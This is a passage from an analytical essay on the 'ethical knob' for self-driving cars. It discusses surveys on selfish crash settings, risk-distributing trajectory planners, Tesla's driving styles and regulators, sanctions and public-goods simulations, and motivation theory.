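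The votes are more encouraging for supporters of a mandatory setting. At least 24% of participants chose the selfish car in secret but did not vote to make it the law. They resemble the people in Gogoll and Müller's argument, who would protect themselves if everyone could but would accept a rule that bound everyone. Bonnefon and colleagues found more resistance to regulation, but they asked whether there should be a rule, while Kopecky and colleagues asked which car people would vote for if only one kind were legal.

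The effect of visibility is less certain than readers might expect from such a large sample. All five questions appeared on one page, so participants could see that they were answering the same question in secret and in public, and could guess what the researchers expected. The page also came near the end of a questionnaire that took about 90 minutes, and 38% of those who started it dropped out. The "visible" choices were in fact as anonymous as the secret ones. On a real road, a badge announcing an altruistic car would work only if owners couldn't fake it.

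### From answers to purchases

None of the people who chose a crash setting in these surveys had to ride in the car. The poll that Bracanović cites, in which 64% said they would let a child die to save themselves, is even weaker evidence, because readers of a robotics website chose whether to answer it. That figure is higher than the 42% that Frank and colleagues found among unhurried "passengers", even though the victim in the poll was a child.

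More realistic experiments exist, but they don't involve deadly choices. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 300 people drove small robotic vehicles over the internet and decided who would give way. Automatic braking made them more willing to let the other person pass. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, 2025) compared physical robotic vehicles with virtual ones in a similar game with 240 people. The physical vehicles encouraged people to return each other's concessions, but AI assistance made them more self-interested again. If realism changes how people give way, it may also change what they choose when they believe a crash could really happen.

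Kuhn, Reit and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Driver off the Hook?*, came somewhat closer to a passenger's experience. They gave 33 people from a university an eight-minute ride in a driving simulator, then described a crash in which the car killed either the participant, an elderly pedestrian or a child. What the car did affected how participants said they felt and whether they intended to use such a car. Recordings of brain activity and facial expressions showed no significant differences, which is unsurprising with so few people.

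The survey samples may also differ from the people who would buy the first cars. Bonnefon and colleagues found that young people and men were keenest on self-driving cars. In most of the online studies by Frank and colleagues, younger participants were more willing to kill the pedestrian, and men were more willing in four of the six. About 65% of the volunteers in the survey by Kopecky and colleagues were women. The share of first private owners who choose selfish settings could therefore be higher than the 45% in that survey.

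## Rare crashes and everyday risk

Some engineers think the debate about ethics settings concerns crashes that will hardly ever happen. In the French article *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (Caradisiac, August 2026), David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth and argues that, in theory, a self-driving car could never face an unavoidable accident. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) reports a milder claim from David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, who expects automation to prevent many problems by removing speeding, exhaustion, distraction and drunkenness from driving.

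### What rarity shows

Twohig would be right about a car that always drove slowly enough to stop for anything that might appear. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car starts braking after 0.3 seconds and then slows by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 16 metres to stop, and it hits the child at about 36 km/h. If it had been travelling at 36 km/h, it would have stopped after about 9 metres. The car could therefore have prevented this crash, but only by slowing down beside every parked van, and somebody has to decide how much longer passengers' trips should take to reduce that risk.

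Slowing down would not prevent every crash, since a lorry can cross the centre line and hit a car that is barely moving. Waymo has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, according to Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025).

The importance of rare crashes depends on whether we consider one passenger or the whole country. Defant's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026) cites 39,254 deaths on US roads in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. If self-driving cars were five times safer, and one in a hundred of the remaining deaths happened in a situation where the car could have put someone else at risk instead, there would be about 79 of these deaths a year nationwide. A passenger who travels 10,000 miles a year for 50 years would have about a 1 in 84,000 chance of ever being in a car that faces such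 a fatal choice. That passenger could reasonably decide that the ethical knob isn't worth setting, even though a legislature would still have good reason to make a rule.

Hölzer's objection is based more on uncertainty than on rarity. A car that leaves the road to avoid someone may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle, and people nearby may react unpredictably. Hölzer explains that UN Regulation No. 157 allows a car with an automated lane-keeping system to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the people in the car and for other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. He concludes that cars should brake by default until they can handle the uncertainty.

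He adds that most such dilemmas would start with someone breaking the law, and he doubts that a car should weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a similar rule. Under this rule, when someone creates a conflict, the car should resolve it with that person, so it may not swerve into a law-abiding car to avoid a bicycle.

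These are good reasons not to let a car swerve on a guess. The ethical knob would then have little effect in a sudden emergency, because the car would brake whatever the passenger had chosen. But a braking rule applies only once a collision is imminent, so it doesn't determine how fast the car was going or how close it was to the kerb. Hölzer himself warns that a system with fewer crashes overall may shift danger from people in cars to more vulnerable road users.

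### Small risks, repeated many times

Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that ordinary driving raises the same moral question as the rare crash. Any choice of speed, gap or lane position makes a collision slightly more likely with one road user and slightly less likely with another. Each risk is tiny, but a large fleet makes the same choice so often that some people will die as a result.

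Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists a billion times with traffic approaching. If the cars hold their line, 30 cyclists and 10 passengers die. If they move 20 centimetres toward the oncoming traffic, 20 cyclists and 15 passengers die. No single overtaking would look like a dilemma, since a cyclist's risk is at most 3 in 100 million each time. Yet the lane position affects who dies, and a car would move over at any passenger weight below about 0.67.

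Turning across traffic involves a similar choice. O'Malley (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026, a Waymo car left a queue on the Old Kent Road in London to turn right and collided with an oncoming motorbike. Whoever was at fault, a car that waits for longer gaps puts motorcyclists at less risk but makes its passengers wait longer.

### A planner that divides risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner, the software that picks a car's path, to distribute such risks fairly. It generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each one:

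risk = probability of a collision × harm from the collision

To get the probability, a neural network predicts where other road users will go, with a spread around the likeliest position. Harm ranges from 0, when nobody is hurt, to 1. It depends largely on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If A collides with B, and they have masses *m*, speeds *v* and an angle *α* between their directions, the change for A is

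*m*(B) / (*m*(A) + *m*(B)) × √(*v*(A)² + *v*(B)² − 2·*v*(A)·*v*(B)·cos *α*)

The square root is the speed at which the two collide, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter one. If a 1,600 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle collide at 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The researchers used US crash records to convert this change, together with the point of impact, into a probability of serious injury. They fitted one formula for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists, and deliberately left out age and sex.

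The risk of a collision varies along a path, so the planner uses the highest value. It sorts the paths into four levels: those the car can't physically drive, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It takes a path from a worse level only if no better one exists. A car behind cyclists would stay there if overtaking them exceeded the maximum. Among valid paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest total score for risk, discomfort and travel time. If no path is valid, it considers only risk.

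The cost for risk combines four principles, most of which have their own weight:

- The Bayes principle adds the average risk to all road users, which favours the path with the least risk overall.
- The equality principle adds the average difference between road users' risks.
- The maximin principle adds the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle subtracts part of the risk to anyone who helped create the danger. It shares the Bayes principle's weight.

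Cars and lorries always bear a little responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous to others. If the self-driving car also bears this responsibility, the effect is like setting the passenger weight slightly below 0.5.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. The scenarios, some of which came from real recordings, covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. The team compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner put passengers at slightly more risk than the selfish one did, but it reduced the risk to other people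 by more, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers judged the planner by the same risk estimates it was designed to reduce. In the simulated crashes, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in their risk model. The other simulated road users did not react to the car, and the test left out the responsibility principle.

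Equal weights can also produce a strange result. Suppose the car has one passenger, there is one cyclist nearby, and two paths differ only in these risks per million trips:

| Path | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Average | Difference | Cost at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The planner takes the second path, which endangers the passenger without making the cyclist safer. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a familiar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. With two road users, engineers could prevent it by giving the equality principle less than half the weight of the Bayes principle.

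Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend particular weights. They suggest that countries or even individuals may want different ones, and that road users should agree on them. A passenger could therefore have a personal setting in this planner, within the limits society had agreed on.

### Risk from the other person's side

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its planner may have its exact path, but the other driver doesn't know that path, so the same gap between them is riskier for her than the car estimates. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in how badly each side would be hurt. That seems mistaken, because the planner's harm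 formula gives a cyclist a far greater change in speed than the car when the two collide.

Their own planner can minimise the car's estimate of its own risk, the risk from other road users' points of view, or the average of the two. These egoistic, altruistic and collective versions correspond roughly to passenger weights of 1, 0 and 0.5. The team ran them in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, most at T-junctions. In one, the car had to turn left across traffic. The egoistic version turned before the other vehicle arrived, while the altruistic and collective versions let it pass first.

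Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The result depended on how well the other road users could predict the car's movements, which the researchers set by hand at three levels. The collective version delayed passengers only slightly, covering about 1% less distance than the egoistic version at T-junctions. The altruistic version covered up to 11% less and produced the highest total risk, because it put its own car in much more danger than the collective version did without consistently making other people much safer.

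These results favour settings near the middle of the knob over either extreme. But the percentages come from a risk model, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. An altruistic car might do better among real drivers, who could see it waiting and adjust.

### What people accept when the risk is small

In Krügel and Uhl's survey, participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 small steps. The chance of a collision was very small, but it was lowest in the middle and rose steeply toward either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant judged one situation.

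When each of the other cars held one person, participants left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When one car held more people, they moved the self-driving car toward the car with a single occupant, by about two steps for each extra person. Participants who imagined being inside the self-driving car moved it about as far as those who saw it empty, even though every step away from the middle raised their own risk of dying. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference was statistically borderline.

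A passenger who counted herself equally with everyone else should have moved the car a shorter distance than someone positioning an empty car. With five people on one side and one on the other, and counting the passenger, a collision would kill either six people or two, a ratio of 3 to 1. When the car is empty, the ratio is 5 to 1. The participants may have been a little self-sacrificing, or they may have forgotten to count themselves.

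Krügel and Uhl started with a representative sample of 4,104 Germans, but only the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly took part, so the final group may be less representative. The sacrifice was also modest, about eight steps out of 99 when five people were in one car, and participants saw the risk as red bars, not as a number. Still, the result fits de Melo and colleagues' finding that people became less willing to swerve into a wall as the shared risk rose. Someone might want their car to accept more risk for others' sake in ordinary traffic but protect its passengers more in an emergency, which would require two settings.

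People also judge everyday driving by more than its risks. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) asked 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy to rate drivers in minor traffic incidents. In one story, a parent is rushing a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The researchers varied whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether they stopped or accelerated, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor crash. In the other story, a man is driving his mother's cat to the vet.

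Obeying the rules raised the rating by an average of 2.7 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Good character added about 2.1 points and a good outcome about 1.1. A good driver who obeyed the rules scored 7.8. A good driver who broke them scored 4.6, almost the same as a bad driver who obeyed them (4.7). Participants' preferred moral theory made no detectable difference.

If people judge self-driving cars the same way, a car that speeds will lose approval even when nobody is hurt. But the drivers in these stories were human, and people rating a car would have no parental affection to take into account. The story about the cat also explained very little of the variation in people's ratings, so most of the support for this prediction comes from one story, about a traffic light.

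### Driving styles on sale

Drivers can already make some of these choices. Adaptive cruise control often lets them set the gap to the vehicle in front, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies on a human to watch the road, lets them choose an overall driving style.

Tesla's manual listed three driving styles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, according to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. In October 2025, the company added Sloth and Mad Max. Gitlin (2025), in *Feds probe Tesla about its “Mad Max” mode*, describes Sloth as accelerating more gently and staying in its lane, and Mad Max as speeding and swerving through traffic to arrive sooner. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla tested a version of Mad Max in 2018 but removed it after a public outcry. Mad Max is close to the aggressive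 "morality mode" that Omoju Miller proposed in 2019.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information about Mad Max after drivers reported that it broke speed limits. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the agency as saying, "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle".

Some headlines called this request an investigation, but the investigation NHTSA had under way began about a week before Mad Max appeared and covered 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. It followed 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that caused 23 injuries, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). Those figures cover Full Self-Driving in general and don't show whether Mad Max is more dangerous than the other styles.

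When Tesla added styles, it seems to have removed a more precise control. In a complaint to NHTSA (2025), the owner of a Model Y wrote that the previous version had let drivers cap the car's speed at, say, 10% or 15% above the limit. The new version had no such cap in the Standard style, and the owner said that it often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles. This is one driver's account, but it points to a weakness of named styles. Unlike a 10% cap, "Standard" has no fixed meaning, so a software update can change how the car drives without the driver choosing again.

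### Whether a driving style is a moral setting

Choosing Mad Max differs from turning the ethical knob toward oneself. In Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, a faster style would give more weight to travel time, while the knob would change how the car divides risk between the people inside and outside. Weaving through traffic also endangers the person who asked for it, so her choice is better evidence of impatience than of how she values her own life against a stranger's.

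It is still a moral choice, because people outside the car share the risk but not the time saved. Suppose a faster style saves two minutes per trip and adds a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone outside. Over 10 million trips, passengers save about 38 years in total, and one stranger dies. Someone who only adds up time might call this a fair exchange if the stranger had 38 years left to live. Leben's objection to adding up small benefits seems particularly strong here, because one person loses the rest of their life while no passenger saves more than two minutes a trip.

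Some styles raise no such question. Gentler acceleration on an empty road, for example, affects only the comfort and travel time of the people in the car. A style becomes a moral setting when it changes the danger to others, and its name may not make this clear. "Hurry" describes the passengers' experience, not how closely the car will pass a cyclist, while "Mad Max" makes it clearer what the driver is requesting. A menu of styles may make bad behaviour easier to ask for, like the dial in Köbis and colleagues' experiments.

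Regulators could limit driving styles more easily than passenger weights. They can measure a car's speed and following distance on a test track, but they would need software records or many simulated crashes to find out how it weighs lives. However, NHTSA's answer to Mad Max relies on a driver who can brake when the car goes too fast. A robotaxi rider who selected "Hurry" could not brake and might not know the speed limit, so regulators would have to hold operators responsible for how the car drove in each style they offered.

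## How sanctions and social norms change the setting

In lecture slides on the ethical knob, Contissa and colleagues ask whether a self-driving car is its user's alter ego, with the same biases the user is allowed to have, or an impartial mediator between people. A personal setting makes the car an alter ego, and a mandatory one makes it a mediator. A middle course is for the car to weigh the passenger's preference together with outside norms and sanctions, so that the passenger may still favour herself but faces a penalty for doing so.

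### Adding a sanction to the decision rule

Let *C* be the cost that other people attach to the selfish manoeuvre, here going straight and endangering a pedestrian to protect the passenger. Adding it to the score for going straight changes the knob's formula, so that the car swerves when

*x*·*p* < (1 − *x*)·*q* + *C*

Suppose the passenger has chosen 0.8, swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and going straight scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Without a sanction the car goes straight, and it swerves only if *C* exceeds 0.22.

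Many sanctions apply only if someone is hurt and the authorities find out why. If a court imposes a sanction *S* only when the pedestrian dies, and investigators detect the selfish choice with probability *d*, the expected cost is

*C* = *q*·*d*·*S*

If detection is certain, *S* must exceed 0.22 / 0.9, or about 0.24. If investigators detect only half of the cases, *S* must exceed about 0.49. A death on the road is hard to hide, but the knob's role in it may be easier to hide, so *d* depends largely on whether investigators can read the car's software records.

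On the same scale, the passenger's own life counts for 0.8, so a sanction of 0.24 is about 31% of the value she puts on her life. If that value is $5 million, the fine would have to be about $1.5 million, or $3.1 million if half of the cases go undetected.

Putting *q*·*d*·*S* in place of *C* shows that a sanction for causing a death works like extra weight on the pedestrian's life:

*x*·*p* < (1 − *x* + *d*·*S*)·*q*

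With one life at risk on each side, the car behaves impartially when the two weights are equal, which requires *d*·*S* = 2*x* − 1.

| Passenger weight (*x*) | Sanction needed if detection is certain | Sanction as a share of the value she puts on her own life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 99% |

If investigators detect only half of the cases, the required sanctions double. For any passenger with a setting above 0.67, the sanction would then have to be worse than her own death, and no fine is likely to be that severe. Sanctions can therefore correct mild selfishness fairly easily, but correcting extreme selfishness requires almost certain detection. A legal cap on the knob avoids this problem because it does not depend on catching anyone.

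A sanction large enough for selfish passengers can be too large for others. Suppose *d*·*S* is 0.6 for everyone. The car of a passenger who has chosen 0.5 would then give a pedestrian's life a weight of 1.1, more than twice the weight it gives hers. It would accept a 90% risk of killing her to spare a pedestrian a 50% risk of death. Courts could avoid this by imposing the sanction only when an impartial car would have swerved, but they would have to reconstruct the risks to both the passenger and the pedestrian after the crash.

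A flat charge for every selfish manoeuvre would distort the car's choices even more, because it would not depend on how much danger there was. With *C* fixed at 0.23, the car would expose the passenger who chose 0.8 to a 5% risk of death to spare a pedestrian a 1% risk.

Engineers who write a penalty into software can make it as large as they like. In the Ethical Decision Head, Mbrice and colleagues set the Kantian penalty at 100 points so that it would exceed any reward the network could earn and thus prohibit the car from using a pedestrian as an obstacle. The passenger's preference can influence the car only if the penalty *C* is small enough for a strong preference to outweigh it.

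### The same fine seen from home

In the formula, *C* affects the car's calculation during the crash. In practice, the passenger pays the fine or the higher insurance premium, and she makes her decision when she sets the knob, long before any crash.

Even a fine of $1.5 million has a small expected cost. On the earlier assumptions about a safer American fleet, a passenger who travels 10,000 miles a year has about a 1 in 4.2 million chance each year of being in a car that faces a fatal choice. Multiplying the fine by that chance, and by the 90% chance that the pedestrian dies, gives about 33 cents a year. The expected benefit of the selfish setting is just as small, so a passenger who calculated perfectly would still respond to the fine, but few people would think about either amount.

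A sanction built into the car's software takes full effect in a crash, whether or not the passenger has thought about it. However, she can no longer choose to risk the fine, and the state or the manufacturer has in effect lowered her setting for her. At a *d*·*S* of 0.6, a setting of 0.8 produces the same behaviour as an unsanctioned setting of 0.5. This version of the middle course is therefore close to a mandatory setting, although passengers who choose different settings still get cars that behave differently.

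Disapproval may influence passengers more than a fine because it can come before any crash. If neighbours can see a car's setting, the owner may feel their disapproval every day. A visible and reliable badge showing the setting would remove one of Gogoll and Müller's reasons for doubting that informal sanctions work among strangers, though the pedestrian and the passenger would still probably never meet again.

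### A public-goods simulation

Contissa and colleagues simulated how such costs might affect a whole population. They based the simulation on the public-goods game, a standard economics experiment. Each player secretly decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor larger than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. Players also keep the tokens they didn't contribute.

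Suppose four players have ten tokens each, and whatever they contribute is doubled and shared equally. Everyone ends up with 20 tokens if all contribute everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. But each token a player contributes brings only half a token back to her, so if the other three contribute everything and she contributes nothing, she ends up with 25. A charge of more than half a token on each token kept would make contributing everything her best choice.

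In the version for cars, the public good is something like road safety, and the tokens represent how altruistic each car is. The population had 1,000 agents, each with a knob that started at a random position and changed with experience. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps, each covering 1,000 accident scenarios, such as one passenger against one pedestrian. The aim was to find the knob position that worked best for both the individual and the group.

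The outcome depended on the cost of the individual's choice, which could stand for an insurance premium, a fine or a moral cost. Average behaviour quickly became egoistic when the cost was low and became altruistic when it was high. At a medium cost, the population took longer to settle. Contissa and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

This pattern is expected from the game's payoffs. In the example with four players, a self-interested player keeps everything if the charge is below half a token and contributes everything if it is above. With 1,000 players and the same factor of two, each token contributed returns only 0.002 tokens to its contributor, so the charge would have to exceed 0.998. Whether a cost counts as low or high therefore depends on how much each player gets back from the public good. A government would need to know that figure for road safety before recommending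 a fine.

Another difficulty is that when either one passenger or one pedestrian is certain to die, an altruistic knob setting changes who dies but doesn't improve public safety. Altruism can contribute to a public good only if the risks or the numbers of people differ, as in the case with five pedestrians. By using a multiplying factor larger than one, the simulation assumes that altruism makes the group safer on average, which may well be true of traffic as a whole.

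Results like these also depend on the motives modellers give the agents. *Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?* (2021) describes neural networks that played a public-goods game with different values for altruism. With a low value, they contributed little and benefited from what others gave. With a high value, they contributed more when others did. With a medium value, their contributions first rose and then fell as others gave more. The researchers could compare these patterns with people's choices in an earlier experiment. A similar comparison for the simulation with adjustable settings would show which of its agents, if any, resembled passengers.

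Contissa and colleagues planned to add reputation and self-esteem to their model. They note that employers value a strong work ethic, and that people seen as generous are more likely to become someone's friend, partner or leader. These additions would let the model include the visibility effect that Kopecky and colleagues found in their survey.

### A knob that the car sets for itself

In the original proposal, the passenger sets the knob and the car follows that setting. Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *A genetic approach to the ethical knob*, explore a car that learns the setting from collisions it has experienced. The aim is a trade-off between the passengers' ethical preferences and social values. Two of the four researchers, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, also helped design the original knob.

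Another of them, Andrea Loreggia, explained the method in a lecture, and students' notes describe how it works. According to *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, the position of the knob no longer represents the passenger's moral attitude. It represents the car's own assessment of how important the lives inside and outside are in the situation it faces. A neural network makes this assessment from several inputs:

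- how many pedestrians there are and how badly the car may hurt them;
- who the passengers are and how badly a swerve may hurt them;
- the moral attitude the passenger has selected.

The network outputs a knob position, which makes the car either turn or go straight, so the same passenger could get a different position in each emergency. This might solve a problem with the fixed knob. When the passenger and five strangers all face the same risk, a fixed setting leads to the same choice whether that risk is 10% or 90%, although some people would swerve only at 10%. A network that accounts for the size of the risks could set the knob lower at 10% than at 90%.

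Engineers usually train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs, to reduce its errors. Iacca and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, a search method inspired by natural selection. A separate neural network controls each simulated car, and at first the cars behave randomly. A fitness function scores the cars' behavior, and the networks with the best scores become the parents of the next generation. Genetic algorithms usually create offspring by mixing the parents' weights and changing a few at random. Over many generations, the search should find networks that score well, though not necessarily the best one possible.

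The score depends on both the passenger's preference and a social norm, which is what the average car would do. If the average car would go straight and this one turns, it receives a reward for doing more than average to reduce the risk of deaths. If the average car would turn and this one goes straight, it receives a penalty.

La Forgia and Orlandi (2021), in the lecture-note collection *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the researchers evaluated the networks in two main ways. The researchers checked how often a network's knob position produced the action favoured by the fitness function, and counted the mistakes in each direction. They also compared the number of victims with the numbers for three other cars: one that always minimised deaths, one that always took the action with the best score, and one that always maximised deaths. The researchers concluded that suitable sanctions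 and rewards can make the cars converge on socially valuable behaviour.

Accuracy only weakly supports that conclusion, because it measures only whether the search found what the researchers had decided to reward. Suppose a passenger is so selfish that no available reward outweighs her preference, and her car meets five pedestrians. The fitness function may then score going straight higher, so a network that goes straight counts as accurate, although four more people die than necessary. The number of victims is a better test because it doesn't depend on the fitness function. The difference in deaths between the car with the best score and the car that minimises deaths shows how many lives are lost because of the reward scheme itself.

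Letting the car set the knob also weakens the legal case for having one. Contissa and colleagues rest the passenger's necessity defence partly on her having chosen the setting herself. If a network chooses the setting, her preference is only one of several inputs, and she may not be able to predict the result. The people who wrote the fitness function have more influence than she does on who dies but are never in danger themselves, much like the programmer of a car with a fixed setting.

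Information about the passengers could also be a problem as an input, because a car in Germany could not lawfully use their age or health to choose between lives. Regulators can read a fixed passenger weight directly. With a network, they could inspect the list of inputs, but they would have to test the network in many different situations to check that it never favours passengers.

### When the norm is the average

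A norm based on average behaviour is weakest in a population where everyone is selfish. If every car goes straight, none is worse than average, so none is penalised, however many pedestrians die. In a lecture, Loreggia made the related point that being a hero among heroes differs from being a hero among villains.

The reward can still start a change, because the first car to swerve does better than average. Whether it does depends on the size of the reward. Suppose all the cars have a passenger weight of 0.8 and keep meeting the case with risks of 50% and 90%, where swerving falls short by 0.22. Suppose also that the "average car" does whatever most of them do. The reward applies only while most cars go straight, and the penalty only while most of them swerve:

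| Reward for swerving | Penalty for going straight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.22 | Below 0.22 | All go straight |
| Below 0.22 | Above 0.22 | Everyone follows the initial majority |
| Above 0.22 | Below 0.22 | The population hovers around an even split |
| Above 0.22 | Above 0.22 | All swerve |

A large penalty can therefore maintain good behaviour only when that behaviour is already common. A large reward can start a shift towards good behaviour but can't complete it, because the reward disappears once most cars swerve. A government that relied on a relative norm would need both a large penalty and a large reward.

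Courts have faced a similar problem with ordinary negligence, since common practice in a trade is often evidence of reasonable care. In 1932 an American appeals court heard a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise hold that a passenger weight of 0.95 was too selfish even if every car on the market used it.

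Theorists who study the evolution of morality usually set such an outside standard. As *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* explains, the philosopher Brian Skyrms used replicator dynamics, in which a strategy spreads if it does better than the population average. In one game, players divide a cake. The researcher decides in advance which strategy counts as moral, such as asking for an equal share, then looks for conditions under which everyone adopts it. The average determines which strategies spread but not which one is moral, so if everyone ends up greedy, the model has failed to produce justice. In a scheme that rewards cars for being less selfish than average, the average also determines what counts as good behaviour, so the standard falls as cars become more selfish.

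The penalty could instead depend on a fixed standard, for example whether an impartial car would have swerved. Every car in the selfish population would then incur the penalty, and any penalty above 0.22 would make them all swerve. But someone would have to choose the standard, which a relative norm seems to avoid. If lawmakers have to agree on a standard anyway, they could write it directly into the software.

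Robotaxis weaken the relative norm further. That norm depends on cars behaving differently from one another, but a company may run the same software in thousands of vehicles. If one company operates nearly all the cars in a city, its software effectively sets the average, so the company could make every car more selfish in a single update without making any of them worse than the others. If two or three companies compete, their cars could all gradually become more selfish without any company standing out.

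In a doctoral thesis, Yoo (2023) proposes two types of self-driving car with different moral preferences and uses a Bayesian game to design incentives for people who disagree. Players in such a game choose without knowing one another's types, but they know how likely each type is. A pedestrian, for example, may not know whether the approaching car gives priority to its passengers. Incentives would then have to work for a mixed population, which seems more realistic than expecting everyone to adopt the same setting.

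### From simulated cars to drivers

Sanctions change how the simulated cars behave because their designers select the networks by score. If a penalty lowers the score of selfish networks, fewer of them survive into the next generation. A driver facing the same fine might pay it, hide the setting, vote against the law or go back to a car she drives herself. She might even feel less obliged to protect strangers once she has paid for the right not to, an effect known as crowding out.

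Simulated cars also face far more scenarios than real ones could. The public-goods simulation used a million, with 1,000 at each of 1,000 steps. At the earlier estimate of 79 deaths a year in situations that involved a choice, the United States would take more than 12,000 years to reach a million such deaths. A car that learned its setting from collisions would therefore have to learn almost entirely from simulated ones, and its behaviour would depend on how often the designers included, for example, a lone pedestrian or a family in the car.

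La Forgia and Orlandi planned to give the cars memories and have them learn how likely different outcomes are, take account of the behaviour they could observe in others, and adapt to society's preferences. The researchers also wanted to put the cars in SUMO, an existing traffic simulator, which would make the traffic more realistic but still not show how passengers react to a premium or a fine. Insurers could test that more directly by offering randomly chosen groups of car owners different surcharges for a selfish setting, then recording which settings they chose and whether they kept them after the surcharge ended.

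## Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in an artificial agent

Suppose a self-driving car swerves into a barrier to spare a pedestrian. The passenger may have chosen an impartial setting only because it lowered her insurance premium. The car's reward function may give the pedestrian's life as much weight as the passenger's, but the trained neural network may have learned a different rule, such as swerving whenever there is a zebra crossing ahead.

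The passenger's motives, the terms in the reward function and the goals the trained system pursues can differ. A fine for selfish settings could weaken the passenger's concern for pedestrians, but it can't change a fixed number in a program. However, a system that learns from penalties may learn to avoid the penalty rather than the harm.

### Care, money and reputation

The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), model how people decide whether to do something that helps others at a cost to themselves. A person may act because she cares about the result, because someone pays her, or because she wants others to think well of her. In simplified form, the act is worth this much to her:

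care + value of money × payment − cost + visibility × (credit for seeming caring − discredit for seeming greedy)

Other people can't observe a car owner's motives, so they infer them from what she does and what she gains by it. Payment makes this harder. Suppose 40 of 100 owners choose an impartial setting because they care about pedestrians, and a badge on each car shows its setting. Anyone who sees an impartial badge can tell that the owner cares. An insurer then offers a $40 discount for the impartial setting, and another 40 owners choose it to save money. Now there is only an even chance that an owner with the badge cares about pedestrians. If a caring reputation was worth $100 a year to one of the original owners, she has lost about $50 of that value and gained $40. If she was only just willing to accept the extra danger of the impartial setting, she may switch to a selfish one.

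Bénabou and Tirole treat a fine for a selfish act as equivalent to a payment for the unselfish one. A fine for selfish settings would give everyone a selfish reason to choose impartial ones, so it could damage reputations in the same way a payment could.

People usually care more about their reputation when their choices are more visible. This fits the survey by Kopecky and colleagues, in which people made fewer selfish choices when others could see them. But observers may suspect that an owner with a badge is showing off, which limits what publicity can achieve. Reputation also depends on what everyone else does. If few people are uncaring and there are few good excuses, a selfish setting brings shame, and each person who gives it up makes it more shameful for the rest. Because the choices reinforce one another, the same population could settle on either a selfish or an unselfish norm.

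The model can apply even when nobody else sees a passenger's setting, because people also judge themselves by what they do. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which many apparent altruists declined to find out how their choices affected others, then chose selfishly. A passenger could similarly leave the knob at its default and never ask what it does.

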